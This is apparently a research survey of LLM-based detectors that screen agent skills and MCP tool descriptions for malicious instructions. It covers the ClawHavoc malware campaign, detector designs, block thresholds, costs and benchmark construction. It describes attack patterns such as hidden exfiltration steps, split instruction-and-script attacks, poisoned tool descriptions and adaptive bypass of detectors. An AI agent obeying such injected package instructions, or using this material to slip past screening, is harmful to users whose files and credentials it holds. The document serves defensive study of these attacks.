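# How well LLM-based detectors find malicious instructions in agent tool packages, and how far they withstand adaptive attack

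## What a tool package is and why its instructions are hard to screen

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and call online services on a user's behalf. People extend agents with tool packages, third-party material that gives an agent a new ability, such as filling in PDF forms or querying a database. One common kind is the skill, a folder of instructions and often scripts. Another is the MCP tool, a function that an outside program offers to the agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools described in plain language. Public sites called hubs, such as ClawHub and skills.sh, let anyone publish, search for and install these packages. Several hubs run detectors, programs that inspect a package to check whether it should be blocked.

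A tool package includes prose instructions that the agent acts on, so the package can do harm without any malicious code. A detector that checks only code will miss such a package, which is the main reason hubs have begun to use language models for screening.

### What a skill contains and how an agent uses it

The Agent Skills *Specification*, which defines the format, requires only one file, SKILL.md. This file starts with a short header, which must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. The instructions follow the header, and the format does not restrict them. A package may also include scripts, reference documents, templates and any other files.

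An agent reads a tool package in stages. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* documentation for its Claude models describes three levels of loading. At startup, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt, the standing text that the model sees before any request. When a request matches a description, the model opens SKILL.md, and the full instructions enter its context, the text it is working from. The model opens other documents in the folder only if the task calls for them. The agent runs scripts without loading their code into the context and sees only their output, which saves computation but also means that an agent can run a program it has never read.

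Once a skill is loaded, its instructions can direct the agent to read documents, run the bundled scripts or call other tools, all with the agent's own privileges (Yang, Ying and colleagues, *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, 2026). The skill format has no field that restricts a skill to narrower permissions. An experimental field lists tools approved in advance for the skill to use, which if anything loosens the limits. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to, so it does not need to break into anything.

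The possible damage depends on where the agent runs. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a skill has the same network access as any other program on the user's computer, so a malicious package could send a file to a stranger. It could not do so through the Claude API, the service that developers call from their own software, because skills there run in a closed container with no network access. Anthropic advises users to treat adding a skill like installing software, and to use only skills from trusted sources.

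### How an MCP tool description reaches the model

With MCP, the text arrives over a connection instead of in a folder. An application such as Claude Desktop connects to one or more MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools, and requests a list of each server's tools. The server returns each tool's name, a schema of its inputs, and usually a description. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the application then combines the tools from all connected servers into one registry that the model can access. The model uses these texts to decide which tool to call and when.

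*Jumping the line* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, reported that in the applications it tested, tool descriptions entered the model's context as soon as the application connected, before anyone had called a tool. A malicious description could therefore change how the model used legitimate tools, even if the user never invoked the malicious one. Asking the user to approve each tool call comes too late to prevent this. Some applications now load descriptions only as they need them, which reduces the exposure, but any description the model reads can still steer it.

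The Model Context Protocol (MCP) offers little help in judging a tool's text. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, that the protocol does not validate the free-text description, and that the schema can hold further descriptions which the model also reads. Servers may add annotations about how a tool behaves, but the MCP specification requires applications to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, so they are weak evidence of what the tool does.

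Checking a tool package once is also not enough, because its list of tools may change over time, and a description that was harmless when checked can change later. Trail of Bits recommends alerting the user whenever a description changes. When a server runs on someone else's machine, a detector can read the tool descriptions it provides but not the code behind the tools.

### Code, instructions, and the two together

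*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a test set of malicious skills, distinguishes three ways a skill can do harm. The malicious content can be code, which does damage when the agent runs it, or natural-language instructions, which the agent carries out with its ordinary tools. It can also be split between the two, so that the agent follows the instructions to prepare something that a bundled script then uses. In a split attack, neither part has to look malicious on its own, so a detector that examines the files one at a time may clear them all.

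Guo and colleagues classify fifteen harmful behaviours. An attacker can produce nine of them, including credential theft, through either code or instructions. The other six target the agent's reasoning, for instance by quietly redirecting its task, and can be produced only through instructions.

Yang and colleagues give the example of a skill that summarises spreadsheets. Its steps are ordinary except for the last, which directs the agent to upload the user's file to an outside address "for validation". This instruction is dangerous even without a script, because the agent already knows how to upload a file.

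It is hard to specify what a detector should object to here, because many honest skills also upload files. A skill described as a client for an online checking service would contain the same step, perhaps in the same words, and there it would be correct. The summariser is suspicious because summarising a file does not require sending it anywhere. This mismatch between stated purpose and action is not proof of malice, since a careless author might really run a validation service and see no problem with uploading files to it. It is still the right thing to look for, but no list of forbidden words or operations captures it.

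### Why defences against ordinary prompt injection do not carry over

Prompt injection means placing instructions in material that a model will read, in order to steer it. Usually the attacker puts them in an email or web page that an agent is processing for someone else. Most defences start from the premise that such material is data and that the agent should not follow instructions in it. Some mark outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's words. Others train models to ignore instructions in data, or to rank instructions by the authority of their source. Some detectors look for any instructions in data. Stricter designs fix the agent's plan from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted.

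Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) argue in *SKILL-INJECT* that none of this fits skills. Users install a skill so that the agent will follow its instructions. SKILL.md contains little besides instructions, so finding one there is no warning sign, and a model that ignored them would make the skill useless. Nor can the agent plan from the user's request alone, because the skill is meant to supply the plan. Screening a skill therefore requires judging whether each instruction serves the task that the package advertises. A model may lack the knowledge to judge this, because skills often set out procedures for systems it has never encountered, where a strange-looking step may be necessary.

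MCP tool descriptions are somewhat easier to screen. A description should cover only what a tool does and when to use it, so commands about other matters stand out. Shen and colleagues suggest stripping imperative instructions from descriptions before the model sees them. That would not work for skills, which consist mainly of such instructions.

### Instructions that are harmful only in some contexts

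Schmotz and colleagues argue further that, for many instructions, even a careful reading of the package cannot settle whether they are harmful. An instruction to share a summary with the team is fine when the agent is editing internal documentation, but following it causes a leak when the agent is working with passwords or confidential files. Whether the instruction is harmful depends on the data the agent is handling and what the organisation permits.

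To test this, they built a benchmark of 202 pairs across 23 skills, each matching an injected instruction with a user's task. In 76 pairs, the instruction is something no agent should ever do, and in the other 126 it is contextual. For each contextual instruction, they wrote one policy that authorises the action and one that forbids it, then ran the agents with one policy or neither in the system prompt. Their attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the injected instruction with no detector in place.

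With no policy, agents built on models from late 2025 carried out between 41% and 79% of the contextual instructions, depending on the model. The authors regard this condition as ambiguous, and some of what they count as successful attacks may be reasonable obedience. The runs with a policy forbidding the instructed actions are cleaner evidence. Averaged over three of the models, the rate fell from 46.8% without a policy to 26.1% with one, so agents still carried out many instructions that the policy forbade. Attacks in scripts succeeded more often than attacks in plain text (71.8% against 53.8% for contextual attacks), in many cases because the agent ran the script without reading it.

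On the plainly harmful instructions, single-attempt rates ranged from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents. The spread still suggests that developers can do a lot about the blatant cases through how they train and set up a model.

The same study tested language models as judges that read a skill before installation. They recommended 88% to 99% of the clean skills and recognised most of the injected ones. However, most judges still rejected a skill when given the policy that authorised the action and so made the instruction legitimate. The exceptions were the Gemini models and one small GPT model. The other judges either could not use the policy or discounted it.

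Schmotz and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor filtering alone will solve the problem, and that agents need explicit rules about what they may do in a given context. Their experiment covered only one generation of models, so it cannot establish that larger models won't solve it. But the point about context still holds, especially for hubs. A hub normally gives one verdict on a package for everyone who might install it, without knowing whose files the agent will handle or what the user's employer allows. A better model cannot infer these facts if nobody provides them. A company that screens packages for its own staff is better placed because it can supply its own policy, provided it picks a judge that takes the policy into account.

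### ClawHavoc and the start of screening

A much cruder attack made the hubs' weakness obvious. Antiy's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by a Chinese security firm, dates the attack's discovery to 1 February 2026. The security company Koi (2026) had audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, the hub for the OpenClaw agent, and found 341 malicious ones. Of these, 335 appeared to belong to a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. The skills' professional-looking documentation included instructions to first install a prerequisite, which was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. Because the malware was stored elsewhere, the packages needed no malicious code of their own. By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, not all from the same campaign.

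A fake prerequisite harms everyone who installs it, regardless of context. A reader who asks why a video summariser needs an unknown program has a fair chance of catching the attack.

Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*, reported on 9 February that ClawHub had added scanning by VirusTotal, a malware-analysis service, after reports of hundreds of malicious skills. According to OpenClaw's announcement, part of the scan is a language model that reads the whole package, starting from SKILL.md. ClawHub automatically approves skills judged benign, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It repeats the scan daily. OpenClaw acknowledged that text directing an agent to do harm triggers no virus signature, and that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

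Yang and colleagues found that, among other hubs, skills.sh displays audits from three outside companies, while SkillsMP, which indexes more than four million skill files, runs no scanner.

### How to count a detector's successes and errors

A few standard measures recur whenever someone tests a detector. Suppose that one examines 1,000 packages, 100 of them malicious, with these invented results:

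| | Detector blocks | Detector passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Benign packages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of malicious packages that the detector blocks, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign packages that it blocks, 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of blocked packages that are malicious: 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

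F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) ≈ 0.71

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. If 10% of packages are malicious, a detector that blocks everything has perfect recall but only 10% precision, and its F1 is 0.18. Recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated from a single row of the table, so changing the mix of malicious and benign packages does not affect them. Precision and F1 depend on the mix, so F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of malicious packages are not comparable. All four measures also need a rule for what counts as blocking, which is not obvious when a detector gives grades or scores.

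These measures describe packages that don't change. An attack is adaptive when the attacker revises it based on what they know or observe about the detector. Attackers on hubs can learn a lot about detectors, because some are open source and ClawHub shows scan results on each skill's page. The natural measure of adaptive attacks is the bypass rate, which is the share of initially caught malicious packages that pass after revision. If attackers revised the 80 blocked packages in the table and 20 of them then passed, the bypass rate would be 25%. Together with the 20 packages the detector missed from the start, 40 of the 100 malicious packages would now get through, and recall would have dropped from 80% to 60%.

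The attack success rate in Skill-Inject measures what the agent does, so it differs from the bypass rate. A package can get past a detector and still fail because the agent refuses to cooperate. To test persistence, Schmotz and colleagues tried each plainly harmful instruction in five variants. On five of the eight models, more than 60% of the instructions worked at least once. The variants were fixed in advance and were not adapted between tries. Schmotz and colleagues expect that a real attacker who tailored the instruction to a particular model and task might do much better.

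## Choosing a detector: how each kind reaches its verdict

A detector has to find suspicious material in a package and then decide whether it justifies blocking the package. It can find an attack but still let the package through because it grades the attack as a minor risk. Anyone comparing detectors therefore needs to know each one's block rule, which sets what findings are enough to block a package.

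In November 2026, Yang and colleagues examined six open-source detectors. Public hubs run four of them, and the other two come from independent developers and had outscored the hubs' detectors in earlier benchmarks. Some of the six don't give a yes-or-no answer, so the researchers had to decide which results would block a package.

### Static rules

The simplest design compares a package's files with a fixed list of patterns. ClawHub's own engine works this way. Yang and colleagues call it ClawHub-Mod because it has no public name. It checks each readable file for signs of behaviour such as credential theft, assigns each match a severity, and converts the matches into a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. The researchers counted only a malicious verdict as a block.

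skillscan-security, by the developer Kurt Payne, also weighs combinations. Some of its rules fire only when two actions occur together, such as reading a secret and contacting the network, because the pair is more telling than either action alone. Each finding has a severity and a confidence score. Under the strict policy that Yang and colleagues used, findings count towards blocking only if their confidence is at least 0.75. The detector blocks a package if one of those findings matches a designated blocking rule, or if their combined score reaches 70. The project's public repository has been archived since July 2026, so anyone adopting it now should expect to maintain the rules themselves.

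Static rules give the same verdict every time, and a reviewer can trace each finding to a line in a file. They also incur no model fees and send no text to an outside company. But they cannot check whether an action fits the package's purpose, so they cannot distinguish the spreadsheet summariser that uploads files from a legitimate upload client. Without that check, the two engines err in opposite directions. In the tests, ClawHub-Mod blocked no benign packages but caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones, while skillscan-security caught 85.1% of the malicious packages but blocked half of the benign ones.

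### Rules with a model that can add findings

Cisco's skill-scanner starts with rules too. It matches patterns and traces how data moves through shell and Python code, for example to check whether a stored password could reach the network. If the user turns on the language model, skill-scanner puts as much of the package's contents as fits into a single prompt and asks the model for a list of security findings, each with a category, severity and explanation.

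The detector then merges the model's findings with those from the rules. Where two findings overlap, it keeps the higher severity. The model can therefore add a finding or raise the severity of an existing one, but it cannot remove a finding from the rules. skill-scanner blocks a package if any finding is rated high or critical. The documentation of Cisco's *Skill Scanner* describes the same threshold. It says that a package is marked as safe if it has no high or critical findings, but warns that this does not guarantee the package is free of risk.

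This arrangement keeps the rules' findings even when the model wrongly judges a malicious package safe. It also keeps every false alarm from the rules, so adding the model can only increase the number of benign packages blocked. Yang and colleagues found that the share of benign packages blocked rose from 12.0% to between 16.6% and 17.8%, depending on the backend model, while recall rose from 36.1% to at least 88.1%.

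Users can change this behaviour. Cisco's *FAQ* describes an optional "meta-analyzer", a second model pass that reviews all findings and filters out likely false positives. With it on, a rule's finding is no longer guaranteed to reach the final report. Users can also turn on a consensus mode, which runs the model several times and keeps only the findings that most runs agree on. Yang and colleagues used neither option, so their figures don't show how well the detector works with this filtering.

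### Rules with a model that can discard findings

NVIDIA's SkillSpector includes a second review in its normal process. Its documentation lists 64 patterns in 16 categories. When the language model is on, three specialised analysers also inspect each file for problems such as injected instructions or a mismatch between what a skill declares and what it does. A further model pass then checks every finding, whether a rule or a model produced it, against the file it came from. SkillSpector keeps only the findings that this pass confirms with a confidence of at least 0.6.

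SkillSpector gives each surviving finding points by severity: 50 for critical, 25 for high, 10 for medium and 5 for low. It adds up the points and multiplies the total by 1.3 if the package contains executable scripts. A score of 51 or more produces the recommendation DO NOT INSTALL, which Yang and colleagues treated as a block. Two high findings therefore lead only to a recommendation of caution in a package without scripts (50 points), but to a block in a package with them (65 points).

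A single critical finding without scripts also scores exactly 50, so "caution" does not mean "probably fine". NVIDIA's guide for people releasing skills, *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, is stricter and advises blocking a release over any critical or high finding until someone fixes it or formally accepts the risk. An organisation that follows this advice will block many packages that the score alone would let through.

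Letting a model discard findings can help or hurt, depending on the model. Yang and colleagues tried three backend models. With Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, the second pass removed more false alarms than the analysers added, and the false-positive rate fell from 17.3% to 7.0% and 10.3% respectively. With GPT-5.4, the rate rose to 22.2%. SkillSpector's default model depends on which provider the user has configured, so two organisations can install the same version with otherwise identical settings and get different verdicts on the same package.

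NVIDIA states that the second stage raises precision to about 87%. Precision depends on the mix of malicious and benign packages, so that figure is a poor guide to precision on a hub where nearly all packages are benign.

### Agents that investigate a package

In the two remaining designs, a model works through the package step by step and chooses what to open next. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard works in three stages. In the first, an agent reads and searches the files to learn what the project is. In the second, it compares the behaviour described in SKILL.md with what the package contains, and records malicious behaviour or exploitable weaknesses with evidence. The third stage drops findings that seem infeasible or harmless and merges duplicates.

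AI-Infra-Guard starts from a safety score of 100 and subtracts a penalty for each remaining finding. It gives no final verdict, so Yang and colleagues treated a score of 60 or below as a block. One high or critical finding, or two medium ones, is enough to reach that threshold. With a different threshold, recall and false-positive rates will differ from the published ones.

skill-vetter is itself a skill. Its instructions tell a coding agent how to audit another package: check the source, read every file, assess the permissions, and classify the risk. It includes a list of warning signs, such as access to credentials, but leaves the agent to decide whether each one fits the package's purpose. The agent finishes with a report and a verdict, and a verdict of DO_NOT_INSTALL counts as a block. No points or thresholds come between the agent's judgement and the outcome.

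An agent that audits a malicious package is exposed to that package's instructions. Yang and colleagues limited the danger by running skill-vetter in Claude Code with only the tools for reading and searching files, so it could not run commands, change files or access the web. Similar limits make sense for any agent used as an auditor, because the damage an agent can do depends on its tools. However, an agent without web access cannot look up who published a package, which is the first step in skill-vetter's procedure.

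### What a scan costs

Yang and colleagues measured the average time and tokens each detector used to scan one skill. Tokens are the word fragments that models process and providers charge for. Static scans, which used no model, took 0.05 seconds with ClawHub-Mod, 1 second with SkillSpector, 4 with skill-scanner and 25 with skillscan-security. The next table gives the figures for detectors that call a language model.

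| Detector | Backend model | Dollars per 1,000 skills | Seconds per skill | Tokens per skill (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| skill-scanner | Qwen3.6 | 0.40 | 69.3 | 11.3 |
| skill-scanner | DeepSeek-V4 | 1.27 | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| skill-scanner | GPT-5.4 | 30.72 | 21.6 | 8.2 |
| SkillSpector | Qwen3.6 | 3.16 | 160.0 | 73.2 |
| SkillSpector | DeepSeek-V4 | 9.96 | 134.4 | 65.6 |
| SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 162.20 | 20.5 | 49.3 |
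| skill-vetter | Qwen3.6 | 1.16 | 77.8 | 95.4 |
| skill-vetter | DeepSeek-V4 | 7.23 | 137.3 | 115.6 |
| skill-vetter | GPT-5.4 | 505.75 | 69.7 | 175.6 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Qwen3.6 | 4.66 | 115.9 | 306.2 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | DeepSeek-V4 | 16.60 | 271.0 | 209.0 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | GPT-5.4 | 553.04 | 109.5 | 169.5 |

The dollar figures are what 1,000 scans would cost at the prices of OpenRouter, which resells access to models. The researchers ran Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4 on their own four graphics processors, so the times for those two models depend on that hardware. They switched off Qwen3.6's step-by-step reasoning for AI-Infra-Guard because a single audit otherwise took more than 1,000 seconds.

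skill-scanner is cheap because it sends one prompt per package, while the others make several calls to read files or review findings. The choice of model affects the bill even more than the choice of detector. With the same detector, GPT-5.4 cost between 51 and 436 times as much as Qwen3.6. One pass over the 85,130 skills that the researchers collected from ClawHub would cost about $34 with skill-scanner and Qwen3.6, and about $47,000 with AI-Infra-Guard and GPT-5.4. A hub that rescans its catalogue pays again each time.

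Among the twelve combinations, those that used more tokens, time or money did not tend to be more accurate. Yang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation of F1 with tokens and with time, which runs from 1 when two rankings agree completely to −1 when one reverses the other. It was −0.23 for tokens and −0.35 for time. The same calculation with their dollar figures gives −0.43. Twelve combinations are too few to show that using more resources makes a detector worse.

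skill-vetter is the clearest example. It reached its best F1, 0.943, with Qwen3.6 at about a tenth of a cent per package, and its worst, 0.879, with GPT-5.4 at 51 cents. SkillSpector went the other way, rising from 0.793 with Qwen3.6 to 0.902 with GPT-5.4, so a dearer model is sometimes worth paying for. A buyer has to test the detector and the model as a pair.

### Using attention to choose what the judge reads

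Three research groups have tried to reduce the resources needed for screening by giving the model less to read or work out. Each first uses a less resource-intensive step to select the relevant material.

Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé (2026), in *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention*, present a detector called Locate-and-Judge. It relies on attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. They hypothesize that an injected instruction can work only if the model reading it gives it high attention. The instruction should therefore rank near the top of the skill's contents by attention, though not necessarily first.

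The detector first splits the skill into spans, such as paragraphs, list items and code blocks. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, then reads the whole skill with a prompt asking it to understand the operational instructions. The prompt tells it not to judge whether the skill is malicious, because the detector ignores the model's answer and uses only its attention weights. For each token i in the skill, the detector averages the attention that the tokens at the end of the prompt pay to it:

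A(i) = [sum of a(l, h, q, i) over all l, h and q] / (|L| × |H| × |Q|)

Here a(l, h, q, i) is the weight that prompt token q gives to skill token i in layer l and attention head h. L is the set of layers used (the last four), H the set of heads, and Q the set of prompt tokens. A span's score is the sum of A(i) over its tokens. The detector keeps the five highest-scoring spans and sends each, with some surrounding text, to a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This model estimates the probability that the span contains a malicious instruction. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the skill.

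In a laboratory test with 21 malicious skills, a refined version of this score ranked the injected span in the top five in 86% of cases and in the top ten in 95%. The judge performed less well. With a threshold strict enough to avoid false alarms, it flagged 11 of the 21 skills when given five spans from each, and 10 when given every span. Limiting it to five spans therefore did no harm, but a difference of one skill doesn't show that it helped.

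Etteib and colleagues then scanned 134,934 skills from three hubs. Two reviewers examined 359 skills flagged by Locate-and-Judge or by the same judge reading whole skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious and 27 were false alarms, which gives the reported precision of 83%. That figure excludes 80 security-testing tools and 121 skills that remained in dispute. Counting all the disputed skills as false alarms would lower it to 47%.

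Locate-and-Judge flagged 109 of the 131 malicious skills, while the judge that read whole skills flagged 81. The gap was widest for skills that hid a harmful instruction among pages of ordinary documentation. These shares are not true recall, since nobody knows how many malicious skills both methods missed. In most of the 22 skills that only Locate-and-Judge missed, its parser had failed to separate the harmful part from the surrounding text. The paper suggests a second, full reading to catch these.

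The judge read 660 tokens per skill instead of 1,878, and the estimated cost of the whole scan fell from $76 to $34. That saving is useful but well short of the tenfold reduction claimed in the paper's abstract, and the $34 excludes the cost of running the small model. Reading every skill in full is already affordable at these prices, so the better argument for the design is that it found more of the hidden attacks. The design focuses on instructions and does not target separate script files, so a user would need another detector for those.

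### Dividing the work for a small model

*SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a detector for organisations that cannot send their packages to an outside provider, perhaps because the files contain confidential code, and that lack the hardware to run a large model. Ou, Deng and colleagues found that small models tend to miss attacks when asked directly whether a skill is malicious, because they have to find, connect and interpret the relevant passages all at once.

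SkillLite uses fixed analysers instead of the model to search every file and record security-relevant behaviours, such as access to sensitive files, outside communication, or attempts to bypass the user's approval. The small model then plays two roles in turn. As Intent Analyst, it reads SKILL.md and writes down what the skill is for and which capabilities that purpose would require. Network use is expected of a deployment tool, for instance, but not of a document formatter. The detector attaches the surrounding source text to each recorded behaviour and combines everything into a report.

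As Risk Adjudicator, the model reads this report and decides whether the skill is malicious. If it is judged malicious, the skill is blocked. The model checks whether the skill's purpose requires each behaviour, whether the files offer an innocent explanation, and whether actions that look harmless separately become harmful together. For the most serious risks, the model must find specific evidence in the skill's favour, and a general appeal to the skill's purpose is not enough.

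Using the small model Gemma4:e4b, SkillLite reached an F1 of 0.905 on MalSkillBench and 0.966 on SkillTrustBench, another collection of test skills. It took 27 to 29 seconds per skill. On malicious skills collected from real hubs, its F1 was 0.807 and it took 19 seconds. Ou and colleagues report no price per scan, since the model runs on the user's own machine.

The nearest competitor to SkillLite on the real-hub skills was AI-Infra-Guard, with an F1 of 0.797 and a scan time of 94 seconds. Their F1 scores were close, but SkillLite missed more malicious skills (26.3% against 12.7%) and AI-Infra-Guard blocked more benign ones (16.7% against 4.8%). Ou and colleagues ran the competing detectors on the same small model wherever they could, so their comparison shows which design makes the best use of a small model, but not how SkillLite would compare with detectors using larger ones.

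The detector needs to know a skill's purpose to catch most malicious skills. Removing the intent role cut recall on SkillTrustBench from 96.1% to 29.2%. The false-positive rate also fell, from 5.0% to 0.2%, even though the model could no longer tell which behaviours were legitimate. Removing the analysers instead cut recall almost as far, to 32.6%.

### Checking text on its way to the agent

The detectors described so far inspect a package before anyone installs it. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one that studied the hubs, places its detector between the agent and its sources. The SkillGate detector runs as a program on the user's computer and relays messages between the agent and its MCP servers. It intercepts tool results, documents and prompt templates before they reach the model. It can also intercept the common command for installing skills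 and stop the installation.

SkillGate first compares the text with 530 patterns. Text that matches none of them passes without a model call. Otherwise, SkillGate extracts up to 20 passages around the matches and sends only these to a model, GPT-5.4-mini by default. The model labels the text safe, suspicious or malicious and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. SkillGate blocks text labelled malicious with a confidence of at least 0.7. It quarantines suspicious text for human review if the confidence is at least 0.5, and otherwise lets it through with a warning. During an installation, quarantine also stops the package from reaching the agent.

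The researchers tested SkillGate on 1,500 real benign skill files and 150 handwritten malicious ones. It caught 76.9% of the malicious files and raised false alarms on 1.13% of the benign ones, for an F1 of 0.817. SkillGate handled two thirds of the files without the model, and it sent the model 77% fewer tokens than reading every file in full would have required. The average check took 0.8 seconds.

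The detector can catch only the files that its patterns match. They matched 135 of the 150 malicious files, so even a perfect judge could not have raised recall above 90%. When the same judge read every file in full, recall was 80.4%, between three and four percentage points higher than when it read only excerpts, with slightly more false alarms. That difference is small for a check that has to finish while a user waits. These results assume an attacker who does not know that SkillGate is in use and has not studied its rules.

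The advantage of this position is that SkillGate inspects text just before the agent reads it, including text that has changed since someone last approved it. But by default, it doesn't intercept the tool descriptions that servers send when an application connects. A user who wants those checked needs to confirm that their configuration covers them.

### Scanners for MCP tools

Detectors for MCP tools use much the same methods on shorter texts. SkillSpector has four checks for poisoned tool descriptions. Three look for suspicious content in a tool's description and parameters, and the fourth uses a language model to compare the description with the tool's code. Four other checks compare the permissions that a package declares with the capabilities its code uses.

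Cisco offers a separate scanner for MCP servers. The directory entry *MCP Scanner* describes three engines that can run alone or together: pattern rules, an LLM judge, and Cisco's cloud service. The scanner inspects a server's prompts and resources as well as its tools.

A clean description is weak evidence that a tool is safe, and Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved* warns that it reveals virtually nothing about what the implementation does. Comparing the description with the code is therefore the most valuable of these checks, but it is not possible for servers that run on someone else's machine.

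A detector that scans tools also covers only part of an MCP system. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) matched existing defences to the parts of the system where they would have to operate. It found that most defences concentrate on the tools, with thin protection for the application that runs the agent, the network connection, and the registries that distribute servers. Yang and colleagues tested their six detectors only on skills, so their accuracy and cost figures do not apply to MCP tools.

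### Which hubs use which detectors

The hubs differ widely in what they run, as Yang and colleagues found:

| Hub | Detectors |
|---|---|
| ClawHub | ClawHub-Mod, SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard |
| skillmd.com | SkillMD Review, skill-scanner, SkillSpector |
| skills.sh | Gen Agent Trust Hub, Snyk Agent Scan, Socket |
| SkillsMP, skills.rest | None |

SkillMD Review is a rule-based tool that reports what a skill can do without grading the risk. The three detectors on skills.sh run as remote services whose internal workings are not public, so users can read their reports but cannot check how they reached a verdict.

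OpenClaw describes a further review of ClawHub packages by its own system, ClawScan, so none of the three detectors in the table makes the final decision. ClawScan considers a package's files, instructions and declared permissions together with the results from SkillSpector, AI-Infra-Guard and VirusTotal. It mainly checks whether the package's name, description, requested powers and contents fit together as a user would expect. OpenClaw uses AI-Infra-Guard's results as evidence but does not let them block an installation on their own. Matches from ClawHub's static rules are only internal context for the review.

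A detector's published accuracy therefore does not measure how well the hub that runs it protects users. Yang and colleagues tested ClawHub's component detectors under block rules suited to each one. They did not test ClawScan's combined review, which users mainly rely on when they see a clean result on ClawHub. That review might correct the components' mistakes or add its own.

### Which design suits which user

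Static rules belong in almost any setup as a first step because they are fast and consistent, and they produce evidence that a person can check. They are a poor defence on their own against malicious instructions written in ordinary language, so a team that must use rules alone should expect to read the packages itself.

For a team that wants to screen packages before installing them and has someone to deal with false alarms, skill-scanner with an inexpensive model is a sensible starting point. With Qwen3.6, it had the highest recall of any combination in the hub study, 95.1%, and cost 0.04 cents per package. A serious finding from its rules stands even if the model misjudges the package. Skill-vetter is a better choice for a team that doesn't have time for false alarms. With the same model, it caught 93.0% of malicious packages and blocked 6.3% of benign ones, about a third of skill-scanner's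 rate. Its procedure is plain text, so a team can add its own policy. But its verdict depends entirely on one agent's judgement, with no rule to fall back on.

SkillSpector's main attraction is its breadth, since it checks MCP tools and looks for known vulnerabilities in a package's dependencies. Its results varied so much between models that nobody should deploy it without testing the exact model they will use. AI-Infra-Guard is harder to justify as the only detector because it used the most tokens with two of the three models and never had the best F1. Its evidence can still help another reviewer, which is how ClawHub uses it.

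The three research designs suit narrower needs. Locate-and-Judge is for operators of very large catalogues who worry about instructions buried in long documents. SkillLite suits organisations that must keep packages on their own machines and can accept missing about a quarter of the malicious skills found on real hubs. SkillGate is the only one of the three that can check text after installation, so it is best paired with a more thorough scan beforehand.

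## Building a test set with labels that can be trusted

A detector has to be tested on packages already labeled malicious or benign. If a label is wrong, the test counts a correct verdict as an error or a wrong verdict as correct. If one kind of attack dominates the collection, the score mostly measures how well the detector handles that kind. The public collections of malicious skills have both problems, so scores on them mean little to a reader who doesn't know how they were built. These collections contain only skills, so an MCP scanner needs its own test set.

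### Collecting real attacks

Wild samples, meaning malicious packages found on real hubs, are the natural starting point because real attackers made them. They are hard to obtain because hubs delete reported skills. For the wild part of MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues started from public security reports, searched for other skills by the same accounts, and recovered deleted skills from the version histories of their repositories. Two researchers reviewed each skill before accepting it.

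The resulting 703 skills are very similar. Of these, 609 (86.6%) deliver malware, usually through a fake prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. Two accounts published 569 of the 703 (81%). Only 12 attack the agent's goals, identity or instructions rather than the computer it runs on. Searching by account probably exaggerates the concentration, because finding one skill by a prolific attacker leads to all the others. But the other main collection is concentrated too. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills on two other hubs and attributed 54.1% of them to a single actor.

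### Generating the attacks that wild samples lack

To cover the rest of the field, Guo and colleagues drew up a grid of attacks. Each cell combines a channel (code, instructions, or a split between the two), a harmful behaviour, and a strategy for placing the harmful part in the skill. Code can carry nine behaviours with four placements, instructions can carry fifteen with three, and split attacks can carry nine with three:

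9 × 4 + 15 × 3 + 9 × 3 = 108 cells

A language model wrote candidates for each cell by adapting documented attacks to real, harmless skills. The researchers then loaded each candidate into a coding agent in an isolated, monitored sandbox and gave the agent a task that matched the skill's advertised purpose. A candidate entered the benchmark only if this run produced evidence of the intended attack. The model could revise a failed candidate up to three times. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed, with at least one in every cell. With the 703 wild samples and 27 from the test suites of existing detectors, the benchmark has 3,944 malicious skills.

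The pass rate was 94.5% for code attacks, 91.9% for split attacks and 75.8% for instruction attacks. The evidence behind these rates differs. Malicious code opens connections, accesses files and starts processes, so a fixed rule can usually compare the sandbox's records with the traces that the attack should leave. An instruction that shifts the agent's goal may change only the agent's answer. A rule can search that answer for expected phrases, but the check relies mostly on a second language model, which judges whether the agent's behaviour changed as intended. Its judgement is sufficient if its confidence is at least 0.7.

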